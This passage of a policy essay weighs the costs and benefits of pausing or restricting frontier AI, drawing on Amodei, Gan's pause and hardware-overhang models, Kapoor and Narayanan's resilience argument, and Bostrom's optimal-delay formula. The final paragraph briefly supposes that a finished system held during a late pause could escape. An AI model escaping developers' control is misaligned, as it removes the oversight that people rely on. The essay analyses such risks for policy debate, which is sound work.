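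Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise the method. The AI Futures Project's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Lifland and his colleagues think it will take many years to make the risk very small. That is longer than the United States' lead over China, so they want an international agreement. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

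In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. He also criticises Anthropic's plan to lead a "race to the top", in which good safety practices at one company push the others to copy them. His reasons are that leading this race also involves Anthropic in the race to superintelligence, and that even its best practices are inadequate. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should not stop states from passing stricter rules, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause.

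Mowshowitz is right that Amodei's estimate needs more support. Anthropic has found and fixed many problems, but that doesn't show how many remain. The AI Futures Project's belief that alignment will take many years is also a judgement, and nobody can reliably forecast when a research problem will be solved. If the two sides can't settle the question, the choice between one year and many depends largely on which mistake would be worse.

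Other critics doubt that companies should set their own limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition. In October someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the draft. A month later, in his second essay, Amodei supported giving the government the power to block both the release of a model and its use inside a company.

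OpenAI has had similar difficulty with its own thresholds. In August it announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached "critical", the highest level in its safety framework, for hacking abilities. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging when a model reaches such a level.

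## What restriction costs, and whether its own effects can be predicted

Premise 5, that the harm an AI system could do grows with its capability, doesn't by itself justify restricting capabilities, because the possible benefits grow too. A restriction is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it delays and any new harm it causes. Estimating these effects takes foresight, which people lack if premise 1 is true.

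### Treatments that come too late

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, postponing it by a year would result in about 31 million more deaths.

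If delaying AI means a drug is discovered a year later, it reaches patients a year later, provided its trials take equally long whenever they start. The need for long trials makes a short delay to AI unimportant only if discovery isn't the bottleneck. If hospitals can run 100 trials a year and 500 promising drugs are already waiting, finding more drugs sooner won't help anyone for several years.

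A better reply is that a limit can exempt medical tools. Aguirre's caps on computing power, for example, would still allow systems that are very good at one narrow task. But if the medical benefits come mostly from general systems that can run a whole research programme, exempting narrow tools would preserve only a small part of those benefits.

### Lost defences, and resilience as an alternative

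Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. Yet they mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do and paid for much of the tools' development.

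Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They recommend using AI to look for weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They call restriction brittle because it depends on a single barrier. Nuclear treaties work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

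Suppose an attack has to get past three independent defences, each of which stops 80% of attacks. Then 0.8% of attacks succeed, or 4% if one defence fails completely. A single barrier that stops 99% of attacks lets through only 1% while it works, but if it fails, every attack succeeds.

Resilience suits premise 1 well because it requires little foresight. A hospital that can work without its computers for a day is better prepared for a hacker, a faulty AI agent or a flood. The automatic trading pause in the 2010 flash crash is another example. But resilience assumes that people survive and have time to recover. It is a weak defence against an engineered pandemic that spreads faster than vaccines, and weaker still against a superintelligence that looks for whatever the defenders missed.

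Resilience depends on governments doing many things well. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has invested little in it, because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, whereas an official can restrict a company with one order. Comparing an ideal version of resilience with restriction as it is actually practised would be unfair. The two can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic tried to provide that time by giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview first.

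### Rivals who don't stop

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He argues that developers can change the odds of disaster by being careful, so he rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. Anthropic's *2028 AI Leadership* adds that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

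According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks that slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He expects a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to be the easiest agreement to reach with China, and a speed limit on self-improving AI to be one of the hardest.

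In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how long a leading country could pause AI development without losing its lead. In his model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The rival needs the extra time because 81% of its progress initially comes from copying the leader's ideas, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. These numbers rest on guesses by the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. If they are roughly right, the leader can pause for several months and stay ahead.

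Slowing only the leader can make the world less safe. Gan found that two kinds of domestic rule, a monthly limit on risk and a delay before companies may use new models for research, made the leader's AI safer but raised the risk to the world. Both rules slow the leader most when its systems are already very capable, which lets a less careful rival catch up at the most dangerous stage.

Lifland argues that the immediate pause he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project favour would show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If China still insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This answers the charge that a pause means surrender, but it assumes that China would take the pause as a sign of good faith and not just as a chance to catch up.

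An agreement might not last, however. The AI Futures Project has sketched a plan in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during such a pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can advance. The time a rival needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to under 6 after two years. With Gan's example figures, the agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth making at all. Even 32 months is well short of the proposed five-year pause, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. A treaty that also limited chip production would give each side longer to respond.

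### A sudden jump when the pause ends

A growing stock of chips is a problem even if nobody cheats. When companies restart, they may have so much more computing power that AI improves much faster than it would have without a pause. Researchers call this a *hardware overhang*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists it among the factors that could increase the danger from AI.

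Gan's equations show how large the effect could be. In his model, AI takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Computing power quadruples every year, and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. If companies paused for two years at the start of this period and then resumed at full speed, the same progress would take about six and a half months. After a five-year pause, it would take about one month, leaving people almost no time to notice problems and respond.

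Companies don't have to resume at full speed, though. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company that starts a year late can keep to its original pace using an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half. It can use much of the rest for safety. An overhang is therefore dangerous mainly if countries lift a pause all at once, and a good agreement would also limit the speed of development afterwards. The countries would have to agree on that limit before the pause, since each would have a strong reason to develop AI as fast as possible once it ended.

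### Who gains power and who profits

Any restriction with exceptions gives power to whoever grants them. In June 2026, people all over the world lost access to Anthropic's two newest models because of a single order from the US Commerce Department to cut off all foreign nationals. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the department cited national security concerns but didn't define them.

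Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers will keep growing. If cheap models soon catch up with restricted ones, a government that wants to keep an ability rare has to control more and more models, and eventually research. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to the military, where the public would know less about it.

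Legislators can reduce this danger by publishing the criteria for exceptions, letting courts review them and making the powers expire. These safeguards work less well when the government keeps its reasons secret. But leaving AI unrestricted also concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to build the most capable systems.

Those companies may also profit from limits. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese competitors. It adds that a voluntary slowdown might prevent stricter laws, such as the Sanders bill, and give companies time to earn back what they have spent. The slowdown would also give them an excuse if progress slowed for other reasons.

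The suspicion about standards is reasonable because meeting them often costs a small company as much as a large one. A $50 million safety review is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for one that takes in $100 million. Legislators could avoid this by applying the rule only to the largest developers. Karpf also worries about the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside companies. If they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check.

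None of this shows that limits are a bad idea, because a rule can make Anthropic richer and still prevent a disaster. Seat belt laws, for example, benefit seat belt makers and save lives. Some supporters of limits have nothing to sell, such as the AI Futures Project, which wants much stricter limits than Amodei does. The companies' interests are a good reason not to let them write the details of the rules, and to give more weight to commitments that cost them money.

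### The symmetry objection

All of these drawbacks are side effects of a deliberate intervention in a complicated world. If nobody can foresee what a capable AI's actions will lead to, it is hard to see how anybody could foresee the effects of a worldwide limit on AI. If people should avoid actions with unpredictable consequences, they should avoid banning advanced AI as well as building it.

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and some of them are opposites. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it matters, but a pause could also become so entrenched that nobody ever lifts it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary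 technology.

The objection works against any argument for restriction that relies on unpredictability alone. It doesn't show that building and restricting are equally dangerous, because one unpredictable action can have a much worse range of likely results than another. Supporters of restriction have three main replies.

One reason to expect restriction to have more predictable effects is that it keeps the world close to conditions people know. Humanity has always lived without superintelligence, so the dangers of continuing to do so are familiar. This argument is convincing for a six-month pause but much less so for a fifty-year ban, because conditions would keep changing as existing AI systems and other technologies spread. McAleese points out that delaying superintelligence could increase the danger from synthetic biology and nanotechnology, which a well-behaved superintelligence might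 reduce. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined, and to raise it otherwise. A ban strict enough to last fifty years would also need a worldwide system of inspection and enforcement, which nobody has lived under before.

Another reply is that people can lift a restriction later, but they can't undo the release of a superintelligence, so waiting keeps both options open while they learn more. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe, and releasing it is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it isn't. Releasing it now is then worth 80 − 60 = 20 on average. If a year of testing reduces the value by 5 and shows for certain whether the system is safe, waiting is worth 80 − 5 = 75. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous systems, waiting is still worth 45. But if they reveal nothing, waiting is worth 15, which is less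 than releasing the system at once.

So waiting is valuable only if people learn from it and then act on what they learn. Bostrom doubts that they always would. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Whoever is in charge might also always be too young and healthy to be in a hurry.

The third reply is precaution. If AI arrives late, people can still enjoy its benefits, but nobody recovers from extinction, so it makes sense to risk delay instead. However, delay is also irrecoverable for everyone who dies while waiting. A 75-year-old with heart disease may not survive a ten-year pause. Defenders of precaution can answer that losing everyone, along with all future generations, is worse than losing some people. That is true, but the likelihood of each loss matters as well as its size. Otherwise a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction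 would justify any delay, however many people died because of it.

### When another year of delay pays

A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that releasing superintelligence now has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that destroys everything a successful release would have been worth. Each year of delay removes a fraction *r* of the remaining risk and costs a fraction *c* of that value. Another year then reduces the expected loss by *p* × *r*, so it pays if

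*p* × *r* > *c*

Delay is worthwhile as long as the remaining risk is above *c*/*r*. If *p* is 20%, *r* is 10% and *c* is 1%, the next year of delay prevents an expected loss of 2% and causes a loss of 1%. Each further year prevents a little less, and after seven years the risk has fallen below 10%, so more delay is no longer worthwhile. The table shows the results for other values of *r*.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year (*r*) | Risk below which waiting stops paying | Years of delay | Risk at release |
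|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25% | 0 | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 7 | 9.6% |
| 20% | 5% | 7 | 4.2% |
| 50% | 2% | 4 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2 | 0.2% |

Long delays make sense only when safety research progresses at a steady, moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. If alignment is impossible and nothing else makes AI safer, *r* is zero and no temporary pause is worthwhile.

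Nobody has measured *r*, so a regulator has to set rules without knowing it. Gan examines a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than a year. In his example, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so the company has to halve the danger almost six times. At the rate Gan assumes, that would take about 17 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety research. The company has 30 months in total, so the regulator can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes.

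If safety research during a pause is productive enough, the gains are large. One of Gan's plans reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all the value of the company's services for two years, but only 13% of their value over five. The 75% is again a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the example shows how the costs and benefits are related, not how large they are. Gan also notes that a pause doesn't remove the danger from systems already in use. If safety research achieves nothing, pausing gives those systems more time to cause a catastrophe.

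### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom uses a more detailed version of the same calculation. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let them stay as healthy as 20-year-olds, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Releasing it immediately would therefore raise average life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

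These limits compare releasing superintelligence now with never releasing it. If people can also wait, Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*k*) ln[*p*(*m₀* + *k*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m₁* is the rate after a successful release, and *k* is −ln(1 − *r*), the continuous version of *r*. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to release at once.

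Bostrom sets the death rate *m₀* at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years that people have left on average. But 62 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, so the model greatly exaggerates how many would die during a short delay. The next table gives the best delay for an initial risk of 20%, first with Bostrom's death rate and then with the actual one.

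| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.75% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 8.7 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The longer delays in the last column are slightly too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The correction still turns several of Bostrom's short delays into long ones, but it doesn't change his point that waiting leads to deaths.

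The assumption about whose lives count matters even more. Bostrom considers only people who already exist. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. If future generations count as well, the people who die during a delay are a tiny share of everyone at stake, and the main downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it, *c* is 0.1%. With *p* at 20% and *r* at 10%, the simple rule then gives a wait of 29 years instead of seven.

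Even if we count future people, it can be rational to release AI before it is perfectly safe. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that people who care only about their own survival have reason to accept much larger risks, so better safety methods might encourage them to release AI sooner. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, objects strongly to Bostrom's conclusions. At 58, he is old enough to gain a lot from a medical breakthrough, but he considers it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development under present conditions.

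Bostrom's practical advice is less extreme than his 97% limit. He expects safety research to be most productive once researchers can study the system they want to release. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that system exists, then pausing for a few months to a few years before using it widely. Amodei had a similar reason for dismissing the 2023 calls for a pause.

A late pause makes better use of the time, but it is also riskier. The finished system would already exist while researchers studied it, and someone could steal it or it could escape. Developers would also have to recognise when to stop, which will be difficult if nobody can predict which abilities the next model will have.
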